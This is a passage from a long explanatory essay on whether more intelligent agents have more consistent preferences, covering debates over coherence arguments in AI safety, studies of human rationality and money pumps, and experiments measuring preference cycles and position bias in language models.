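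| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Share without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | About 12% |
| 10 | 45 | About 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | About 1 in 10 million |

An agent that tossed a coin to choose between each pair of options would pass a consistency test with three options 75% of the time. With ten options it would almost certainly fail, so an agent that passes must have some order in its choices. That order needn't be intelligent, since an agent that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would pass with any number of options.

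The table assumes that every choice expresses a strict preference. If the agent may also be indifferent, each pair has three possible answers, and 13 of the 27 patterns for three options are consistent. But a tester who sees only what the agent picks can't tell preference from indifference. As Ngo points out, an agent that is indifferent between everything can pick anything without contradicting itself, so indifference is also compatible with any behaviour. One reader replied that exact ties are vanishingly rare among the possible ways of assigning values to outcomes, so we can usually ignore them. A tester can also test for indifference by charging for swaps. An agent that pays a cent to exchange A for C isn't indifferent between them, provided it cares about the cent.

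Independence also rules out some patterns. Allais's pair of choices has four possible combinations of answers, and expected utility theory allows two. Someone who takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice must take the 34 tickets that pay $2,400 in the second.

Here too, a new description of the outcomes undoes the result. Let the disappointing kind of nothing, which people get after passing up a certain $2,400, be an outcome of its own, with a utility of −1. Give the ordinary kind 0, $2,400 a utility of 0.96, and $2,500 a utility of 1. The first choice is now between

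$2,400 for certain: 0.96

the gamble: 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.96 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.9536

and the second is between

34 tickets for $2,400: 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.3264

33 tickets for $2,500: 0.33 × 1 = 0.33.

Taking the certain money and then the riskier gamble now maximises expected utility. Redescribing the outcomes like this is well known in decision theory, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a section on it. It seems fair in Allais's case, because people do feel disappointment and care about it, but it seems much less fair to defend the twitching robot's behaviour as consistent by supposing that it values one exact sequence of twitches.

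### Which differences could matter to anyone?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, tried to turn this sense of unfairness into a definition. Yudkowsky expects optimisation to remove incoherent behaviour because such behaviour wastes something the optimisation process selects for. So Dai proposed grouping histories together if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Each group counts as one outcome, and an agent's utility function has to give every history in it the same number.

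This proposal blocks Shah's construction. A robot that twitches left or right a hundred times has about 10^30 possible sequences, and nobody is likely to breed, train or build anything to produce a particular one. All the sequences therefore belong to the same group, and no utility function can rank the robot's own sequence above the rest. The robot still counts as consistent, because it may be indifferent between them. But the proposal counts against Ngo's traveller if we assume that many processes select for having $150 and none select for going in circles.

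Ngo replied that an argument of this kind rests on particular facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments then add little. He seems right that the information comes from those facts. But Dai could fairly say that he was only trying to show that Yudkowsky's claim has content, and on Dai's reading it does. That reading also requires agents that such a process has shaped. In a companion to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have been under strong, general pressure of this kind.

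Another critic made a similar case with bacteria. An *E. coli* searching for food has limited energy. If we assume that food and energy are what matter, the theorems give testable predictions about how it should swim. The critic thought readers had concluded from Shah's essay that the theorems almost never apply, even though limited resources are everywhere. Shah agreed that in concrete cases the necessary assumptions are often obvious and the theorems do yield predictions. He had meant to attack only the abstract argument that starts from the word "intelligent" and uses no other facts.

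Ronny Fernandez gives a different reply, which keeps the outcomes as they are and considers whether a utility function helps us predict the agent. He grants that the twitching robot maximises some utility function, but points out that we can't use this to predict anything, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. A computer program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action that maximises Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, working through a chess program's code by hand would take far too long, but we can predict its moves fairly well by asking what we would do if we wanted to win. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

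Shah objected that many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, and that this shows only how little they know about laptops. This objection works against a test that depends on what the observer knows. Fernandez's second version instead tests whether the shortest program that predicts the system treats it as a maximiser. A laptop would presumably fail that test however little its owner knew. But nobody can find the shortest program in general, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K in Legg and Hutter's formula.

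Physical limits may also restrict how arbitrary an agent can be. If a robot makes one of two observations at every step, there are about 10^90 possible sequences after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A policy with an unrelated response to each sequence would need a table too big to build. The researcher who corrected Shah's construction thought this was one reason to expect intelligent agents to be somewhat goal-directed. But the limit only excludes policies without any pattern, and Shah replied that it's easy enough to build a robot that twitches at random.

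### Do agents care about outcomes?

Years later Yudkowsky replied to Shah in a comment under the original essay. He thought Shah had missed how the argument works. The theoretical example is a trader who takes pennies from someone whose preferences over fruit are cyclic. In practice, he argued, almost any training environment for AI grades an agent on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles get lower grades. Natural selection also works against such strategies, which is why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked their desires. One can imagine an agent that always wants to trade fruit in circles, but training and evolution don't produce one.

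A reply in the same thread divided the argument into two steps. First, something has to make the agent care about outcomes, meaning how the world ends up rather than how it gets there. Second, an agent that cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them will act like an expected utility maximiser. Shah had argued only that the second step depends on the first. The reply accepted Yudkowsky's remarks about training as a legitimate reason to believe the first step. But those remarks are a prediction about what developers will do, which no theorem about preferences implies. The two sides then argued about whether the phrase "coherence arguments" covers both steps or only the second, and didn't settle it.

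A good deal of evidence supports the prediction. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes versions that reward a correct answer or give partial credit for the number of tests a piece of code passes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a standard part of training language models. A model that wasted its limited steps going in circles would tend to solve fewer problems and so earn less reward.

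But whether an AI's preferences concern only outcomes depends partly on its developers, who can also grade how it achieves them. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that make phone calls for people. These agents shouldn't keep ringing someone who doesn't answer, call outside business hours, or skip a required identity check. Rewarding only results can't teach them this, because breaking the rules often makes an agent look more successful. Li and Shi therefore reward the outcome but penalise rule-breaking along the way. An agent trained like this might spend a minute on an identity check that doesn't change the result, and a tester who looked only at results would consider that minute wasted.

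The reply to Yudkowsky also described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. They want the share prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 666, and don't care about ending the lesson with lots of fake money. Nobody would take the obvious chances to make a profit, which would be everywhere. Another reader objected that the pranksters would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who followed a consistent strategy, so markets tend to become coherent even if nobody in them wants it.

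That is a fair point about markets, but it depends on some of the players wanting money. If the whole class wants funny numbers, nobody will take over when the pranksters go broke. Grace's argument that consistency exerts a force has a similar limit, since the force acts on goals an agent already has.

Yudkowsky is probably right that agents trained mainly on results will tend to lose the preference cycles that worsen their results, and a theorem about whole histories is no reason to doubt it. But he has argued only that a certain kind of training produces a certain kind of consistency. This doesn't show that an agent trained in some other way, or for some other purpose, would have to be less intelligent if it lacked that consistency.

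### What a tester has to decide first

Anyone comparing two agents for consistency has to decide which differences between outcomes count, and that decision can change which agent is judged more consistent. Suppose a tester offers two agents tea or coffee, at two times of day and in two kinds of cup, and both agents care which they get.

| Offer | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, china cup | Tea | Tea |
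| Morning, paper cup | Tea | Coffee |
| Evening, china cup | Coffee | Tea |
| Evening, paper cup | Coffee | Coffee |

Suppose one agent prefers tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, while another switches its preference within the same morning depending on the cup. A tester who thinks only the time of day matters will find the first agent consistent and the second inconsistent. A tester who thinks only the cup matters will reach the opposite verdict. Both agents are consistent if both differences count, and inconsistent if neither does.

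Any rate of cyclic choice that researchers measure in an AI model also depends on their decision to treat an option as the same when it reappears in another question, perhaps with different wording or in a different place on the list.

We could count only the differences that the agent itself cares about, but we would need to know what those are before we could test whether its preferences are consistent. If we judge by its choices, the second agent's switch from tea to coffee is just as good evidence that it cares about cups as that it contradicts itself. Repeating the offers would help a little. If the agent chose coffee every time the cup was paper, caring about cups would be the better explanation, and if it switched with no pattern we could find, indifference or inconsistency would be. With people, we usually settle the matter using background knowledge, such as that some people dislike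 tea in paper cups. This is much harder with an AI system whose concerns may be unlike ours.

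## Are more intelligent people more consistent, and does inconsistency cost them?

Psychologists and economists know enough about ordinary human tastes to test whether people's preferences are consistent, and they have tested thousands of people. If intelligence makes agents consistent, or if consistency is evidence of intelligence, people who do well on intelligence tests should tend to have more consistent preferences. They do seem to, but the connection is weak.

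### What IQ tests leave out

Keith Stanovich treats rationality as a separate trait from intelligence, partly because the questions on IQ tests look nothing like measures of decision-making (Stanovich and West, 2014). *What intelligence tests miss* defines rationality as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and having beliefs that fit the evidence. Its examples of irrationality include inconsistent preferences caused by framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. A patient might agree to an operation that 90% of people survive but refuse one that kills 10%.

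IQ tests could still measure rationality indirectly if people who scored well on them also tended to be more rational. Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on a range of tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other predicts, so intelligence predicts only about 4% to 12% of the variation in performance on these tasks.

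Some errors seem almost unrelated to intelligence. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many thinking biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These biases included framing effects and certainty effects that violate the axioms of expected utility theory in the way Allais described. Cognitive ability did help people avoid some other errors, such as accepting a bad argument because they believed its conclusion.

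So intelligent people may be no better than anyone else at keeping their preferences consistent. Or they may have thought about Allais's choices and seen nothing wrong with them, in which case the result counts against the independence axiom as a test of good reasoning. Stanovich and West found that the framing effect is unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of the question. This design shows that two groups answer differently, but it can't show which individuals would have contradicted themselves.

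Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a stronger connection, a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence. They gave 331 people several tests of each and estimated each ability from what its tests had in common, which removes much of the noise in any single test. But their rationality tests were about logic and probability, such as whether people realise that two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. None of the tests measured people's preferences, so 0.54 isn't the correlation between intelligence and consistent preferences.

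### How economists score consistency

Economists usually infer preferences from what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, they reveal that they like the first at least as much as the second. They would contradict themselves if they later bought the second when the first was cheaper. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that only appear over a chain of several purchases.

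Here is a shopper who breaks it in two purchases:

| Week | Apple | Pear | Buys | Pays | Other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and kept $2, so they must prefer the first. In week 2 they could have bought the first basket and kept $2, so they must prefer the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit fits both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some such function fits all of them.

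Almost everyone breaks the rule occasionally, so economists want to know how badly. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes Afriat's efficiency index as the most common measure. To calculate it, we pretend that the shopper had only a fraction e of what they spent each week, and count another basket as affordable only if it fits this smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In both weeks, this shopper spent $10 and the other basket cost $8. If e is 0.9, the budget is $9 and the other basket would leave $1 over, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the budget is $8 and the other basket would leave nothing over, so the contradiction disappears, because the shopper could like both baskets equally. The index is therefore 0.8, and one can think of the shopper as wasting up to 20% of their money.

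*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains a second measure, the money pump index, with an imaginary trader. The trader buys each basket for $8, at the prices that make it cheap, and sells it to the shopper for $10, at the prices that make it expensive. The trader makes $4 from a shopper who spends $20, so the money pump index is also 20%. A third measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. Here it is 50%, because either purchase is consistent without the other.

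These scores don't cover every requirement of consistency. GARP requires complete and transitive preferences but not independence, so someone whose preferences violate the independence axiom could still score a perfect 1. The scores also depend on treating a pear in week 1 as the same good as a pear in week 2, though they may not be the same to a shopper who had guests in one of those weeks.

### Who scores well?

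Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, scored 1,182 Dutch adults on Afriat's index. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. In one round, for example, they might choose either 100 points in the blue account, 50 in the red, or a mixture on the line between those two options. A computer then picked one account at random, and the person got only the points in that account. At the end, everyone received real money for one of their rounds.

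The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. Choi and colleagues found that low-income people scored 3.3 percentage points lower than high-income people, and less educated people scored 2.6 points lower than more educated people. Women scored 2.4 points lower than men, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people.

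Among people in charge of their household's finances, those who scored one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) also had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. The result barely changed when the economists also adjusted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

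Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. This is reasonable, but people who are inattentive in an online experiment may also be inattentive to their savings, and a personality questionnaire may not detect this. The result also doesn't mean that inconsistent people lost their money through inconsistency, because Afriat's index measures how much someone could have saved in the experiment, not whether anyone took advantage of them outside it.

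Someone can also get a perfect score while choosing badly. A person who always puts every point in the blue account is perfectly consistent, even when the red account offers twice as many points and is just as likely to pay out. About 2.5% of the participants did something close to this. To detect such choices, the economists added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped, then recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. But adding this stricter score to the original one didn't help predict wealth.

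The study measured cognitive ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test isn't a full IQ test, but scores on it correlate well with scores on longer tests of general ability. Among the 467 people who did both the test and the experiment, the correlation between test scores and consistency was only 0.193. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, even after adjusting for consistency, so the two scores seem to measure partly different things.

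Education has a clearer effect. In *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018) studied a programme in Malawi that gave randomly chosen students a year of financial support for their schooling. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* gives the sample as 2,812 girls in 33 public schools. The students who received the support later made more consistent choices. Because they were selected at random, the difference can't be due to more consistent girls having chosen to stay in school. Schooling may therefore be one reason why consistency and intelligence are correlated.

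### Is consistency a trait?

Scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated, which is why psychologists talk about general intelligence. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at puzzles with shapes. If consistency were a general trait in the same way, people who were consistent in one setting should tend to be consistent in others.

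Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of records of how much meat and how many vegetables each customer bought, and invited 1,055 of these customers to make choices much like those in the Dutch study. Customers who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket than the other customers.

Consistency scores agreed more closely between experiments. When another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money and food, their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. In the supermarket, consistency depended on things like the season, the time of day and discounts, so some of the apparent contradictions may not be contradictions at all. For example, a customer who buys extra meat for a festival has a good reason to depart from their usual pattern. This makes the missing correlation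 between the supermarket and the experiments less surprising. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills, some of which matter in an experiment and others in a shop.

Even within one experiment, a person's score can change a lot from one attempt to the next. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight datasets from over 1,600 participants. In their own experiments, people divided money between themselves and their best friend, then repeated the task. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. By the standard they used, reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and above 0.9 is excellent. Full IQ tests usually score above 0.9.

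Afriat's index was much less reliable. In a study of 148 people who made 40 choices each time, its reliability was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on whether the choices appeared as a diagram, a slider or a list. It was 0.51 when some of the same people came back five months later. Nitsch and colleagues also split each person's choices in the Dutch data in half and compared the halves. The reliability was 0.503 for Afriat's index and 0.158 for the Houtman–Maks index.

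Letting people revise some of their choices didn't help, so careless mistakes don't seem to be the explanation. The main problem seems to be that people differ so little. Nearly everyone in these experiments was highly consistent, so even small measurement errors could change how people ranked. Using one of a person's scores to predict another was about twice as inaccurate as guessing the average for everybody.

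The same test is more reliable when people's true scores are more widely spread. Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If both variances are 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If true scores were spread three times as widely, their variance would be 9, and the same test would have a reliability of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

This makes a consistency score weak evidence of one person's intelligence. If one person scored 0.95 last week and another scored 0.90, you can't be confident that the first is more consistent, let alone more intelligent.

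But unreliable scores also make correlations look weaker than they are. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which would raise Choi and colleagues' Dutch figure from 0.193 to about 0.27. That is slightly too high, because the reliability figure is for only half of each person's choices, but correcting for errors in the three-question reflection test would raise it again. The true correlation between consistency and cognitive ability could therefore be stronger than 0.193, though it is probably still modest.

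Consistency could still be related to intelligence in general, despite the lack of variation among people. Nitsch and colleagues simulated participants who chose at random, and more than 99.9% of them broke GARP in the 40-choice version, so the test easily distinguishes people from random choosers. Perhaps any creature as intelligent as an adult human is fairly consistent, and we'd see a strong relationship if we compared a much wider range of agents. Studies of people can't test that possibility.

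### Has anyone become a money pump?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They use "coherence" for a family of rules that includes transitivity and the rules of logic and probability. A search for studies of money pumps and transitivity found 107 articles, none of which described anyone being continually exploited because of intransitive choices among three or more options.

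The three psychologists then searched for preference reversals, in which people's choices conflict with the prices they set. Suppose someone has to choose between a lottery ticket that will probably pay a small prize and one that has a small chance of paying a large prize. They choose the safer ticket, but say the lowest price they'd accept is $3 for the safer ticket and $5 for the riskier one. A trader can sell them the riskier ticket for $5, swap it for the safer one, which they prefer, and then buy that back for $3. They end up with no ticket and $2 less than they started with.

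The search found 1,036 articles, but only four studies tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of them, by Cherry and colleagues, people at first reversed their preferences 33% of the time. After three rounds of arbitrage, in which the experimenters exploited reversals much as the trader does, the rate had halved, and after nine rounds it was below 5%. In another, by Chu and Chu, the number of reversals in a group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In an earlier study by Berg and colleagues, the number of reversals was already low and did not fall, but arbitrage reduced their average cost by 39%.

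Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that inconsistency harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one of the new ones was worth a closer look. But, as Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, this lack of evidence doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless. Most researchers never looked for harm, perhaps because they thought it was obvious, and some who looked and found none may not have published.

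The arbitrage experiments are also good evidence for the other side. People became more consistent when someone took their money, as Yudkowsky would expect, since he argues that pressure to get results removes obvious waste. On this view, one reason we don't meet human money pumps is that people stop trading after losing a few dollars. Being exploited can teach people to be more consistent even if their total loss is small.

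It's less clear whether the participants made their preferences more consistent in general or only learned to ask for less money for risky tickets. Experiments without arbitrage give mixed results. Cox and Grether found that reversals became much less common over five rounds of an auction, while Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that experience of a market eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

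Inconsistent people sometimes do better. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson in which more than 800 people worked through 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. This is only one experiment, and the Dutch study, which points the other way, is probably the better guide to how people fare because it covers a lifetime of decisions. But the experiment shows that violating the axioms need not leave people worse off.

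### When a useful rule produces a cycle

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a sensible rule can lead to inconsistent choices. Their clearest example is a model by the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal uses up one unit of energy in each period. It starves if its reserves reach zero, and it can't store more than 40 units. In each period it looks for food in one of two patches, where it either finds two units or finds nothing. There are three kinds of patch:

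| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38 units, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. An animal that avoided this cycle would be less likely to survive.

The choice depends on how quickly the animal could recover if it ran low. Patch C is better than B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. If an animal with 15 units starts feeding only in C, its chance of starving before its reserves are full is about 1 in 14 million. If it feeds only in B, the chance is about 5%. An animal that can fall back on C can therefore stay in A for now, where there are no predators. An animal with only A and B has to start building up its reserves much earlier, so it goes to B.

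Arkes and colleagues conclude that transitivity can't be a universal test of rational behaviour. The example does show that a tester who recorded only which patch the animal chose would wrongly call it irrational. But the animal always does whatever gives it the best chance of surviving, so its goal is consistent. Choosing A when C will be available later is a different option from choosing A when only B will be, and the cycle disappears once we describe the options that way. Arkes and colleagues also say that inconsistent behaviour can come from consistently following one strategy.

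Rules that look at one feature at a time give them a better case against requiring consistency. Someone using such a rule to compare two investments would pick the one that did better on the most important feature, and look at other features only if that one didn't decide it. Rules like this can produce cycles, much as the flat-hunting program's did. But in a study of 51 environments, Şimşek found that at least 90% of comparisons met conditions under which a one-feature-at-a-time rule gives the same answer as a formula that weighs every feature. Someone who uses the rule therefore saves a lot of effort and rarely gets a worse answer. Russell's bounded optimality rests on the same reasoning. It would be odd to call someone less intelligent for using the rule because it occasionally produces a cycle.

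### Do more intelligent things seem less coherent?

The studies so far compare people with one another, but in 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to compare people with animals, organisations and machine learning models. He suspected that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet we pursue conflicting goals, change them over time and often sabotage ourselves.

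To test the theory, he asked four acquaintances to list well-known people, other organisms, human institutions and machine learning models, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All of them had or were working towards PhDs, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. No one did both rankings or knew the hypothesis, so the raters couldn't adjust one ranking to fit the other.

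Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Machine learning models also ranked much lower for coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence.

An obvious objection to the survey is that it correlates raters' impressions of the 60 entities, without observing any of their choices. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the question in different ways. He had asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess. An entity can meet one of these criteria better than another. Someone who cares about their family, their job, their garden and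 Portuguese history may satisfy all four axioms but look much less single-minded than an ant.

Greater intelligence could also make something seem less coherent when it isn't. Sohl-Dickstein points out that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand fewer of the things crows do because they are more intelligent. A rater who can't see the purpose of an action may well attribute it to confusion. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and asked for better measurements. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues tried to provide them for AI models by comparing each model's answers over repeated attempts.

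## Are more capable AI systems more consistent?

People are a poor test of whether intelligence and consistency go together, because nearly all of them are fairly consistent. AI models differ much more in ability, and researchers can put the same question to each of them thousands of times. In these tests, more capable models tend to have fewer cyclic preferences. But some other kinds of consistency that researchers have measured don't reliably improve as models get better.

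### Fewer cycles in larger models

*Utility Engineering* tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Then they picked random sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles in the model's preferences.

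A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of these sets. The tested models produced cycles much less often as their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went up. The largest models produced them in less than 1% of sets.

The researchers also tried to fit a utility function to each model. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is then

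P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The number inside the outer brackets is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

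The evidence about completeness is weaker. *Utility Engineering* treats decisiveness as a sign of it, and larger models were more decisive. But only a preferential gap violates completeness, and an indecisive model may be indifferent instead.

The larger models looked less consistent in one respect. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and some other sum after a delay of up to five years. As models grew, hyperbolic discounting described their answers better and exponential discounting described them worse. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which plans on Monday to wait for $30 on Wednesday but then takes $16 on Tuesday, discounts hyperbolically. An exponential discounter might halve a payment's value for each day of waiting. On Monday it would value the $16 at $8 and the $30 at $7.50. On Tuesday it would value them at $16 and $15, so it would prefer the $16 on both days.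 If the larger models acted on their answers, they would be more likely than the smaller ones to change their minds as a payment came closer.

The researchers excluded models without a consistent discount curve from the main analysis, so the trend describes only models whose answers were consistent enough to fit one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports an extreme and inconsistent bias towards the present in language models, which step-by-step reasoning made stronger in smaller models.

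Cycles are also rare when models choose between investments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Because even the small model scored 0.957, greater capability could raise the score only slightly. However, the models broke the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule under which adding a third portfolio to a choice between two shouldn't change how often a model picks the first relative to the second. This rule differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

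### When models have to do what they choose

A model asked about a hypothetical choice, such as whether it would prefer a parrot, doesn't have to act on its answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choice matter more by requiring 20 models to perform the task they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, most of them from the website Quora, and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models didn't know this in advance.

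Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the models scored from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model chose one item from each of 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of work tasks. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the index and the logarithm of the cycle rate.

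Some of these cycles come from position bias, a tendency to choose whichever option appears first, or second. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a model that always chooses the first one will produce about as many cycles as one that chooses at random, even though it is following a simple rule.

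The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the models that, given two equally attractive options, would choose the one in their favored position at least about 76% of the time. On the questions, 14 models remained and the correlation was −0.60. This was still statistically significant, but the correlation between the models' ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, was not. On the work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur 42% of the time if there were no real link.

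With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for work runs from about −0.7 to +0.35, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for questions, or zero.

Wang and colleagues think the results for all 20 models are more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or muddled values. Including every model is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model. A trader who noticed that it always took the first option could list the unfavourable swap first. But if we want to know whether capable models have better-organised values, it makes sense to remove the biased models, because their choices may be very weak evidence of what they value.

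### Averaging can create a ranking

*Utility Engineering* deals with position bias by averaging a model's answers over both orders. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the averages can fit a ranking that none of the separate sets of answers fits. For example, suppose a tester offers a model every pair from A, B and C, then offers the same pairs again with the options swapped.

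| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

The model's preferences form a cycle in both orders, but the cycles run in opposite directions. The average looks like a mild preference for A over B and for B over C, though the model held neither preference in both orders.

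Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two actions was morally worse. Each action violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. Each model compared all 21 possible pairs of principles 12 times, once in each order at each of six levels of severity. The researchers didn't need to repeat the questions, because they could read the probability the model gave each answer before it produced one.

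In 36 of the 60 sets, the violations could be ranked so that, in all 21 choices, the model gave the higher-ranked one at least a 50% chance. A model choosing by coin toss would do this in about one set in 416, so the choices clearly had some order. But only 8 sets met a stricter threshold of 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the 50% threshold in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% threshold in 6.

Reversing the order of the options in each pair changed the model's ranking or its set of cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, four of the five models had a complete ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets.

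A model could have good reasons to rank the principles differently at different levels of severity, since serious disloyalty may be worse than serious unfairness even if the reverse is true in minor cases. It's much harder to think of a good reason to change the ranking just because the options were presented in a different order.

Averaging alone doesn't explain the trend in *Utility Engineering*. If models answered at random, averaging wouldn't remove their cycles, so the larger models' averages must reflect more of a real preference order. But even when the averages contain few cycles, someone who asks each question once may get inconsistent answers.

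Five models are too few to show whether capability makes a difference here. All five also ran with reasoning turned off, so they answered without first writing out any steps, and Wasson and colleagues don't know whether reasoning would have made the models' choices more orderly.

### Does a better option win more often?

A tester can also look for inconsistency by improving one of the options. An agent that prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, should also prefer the improved version to B.

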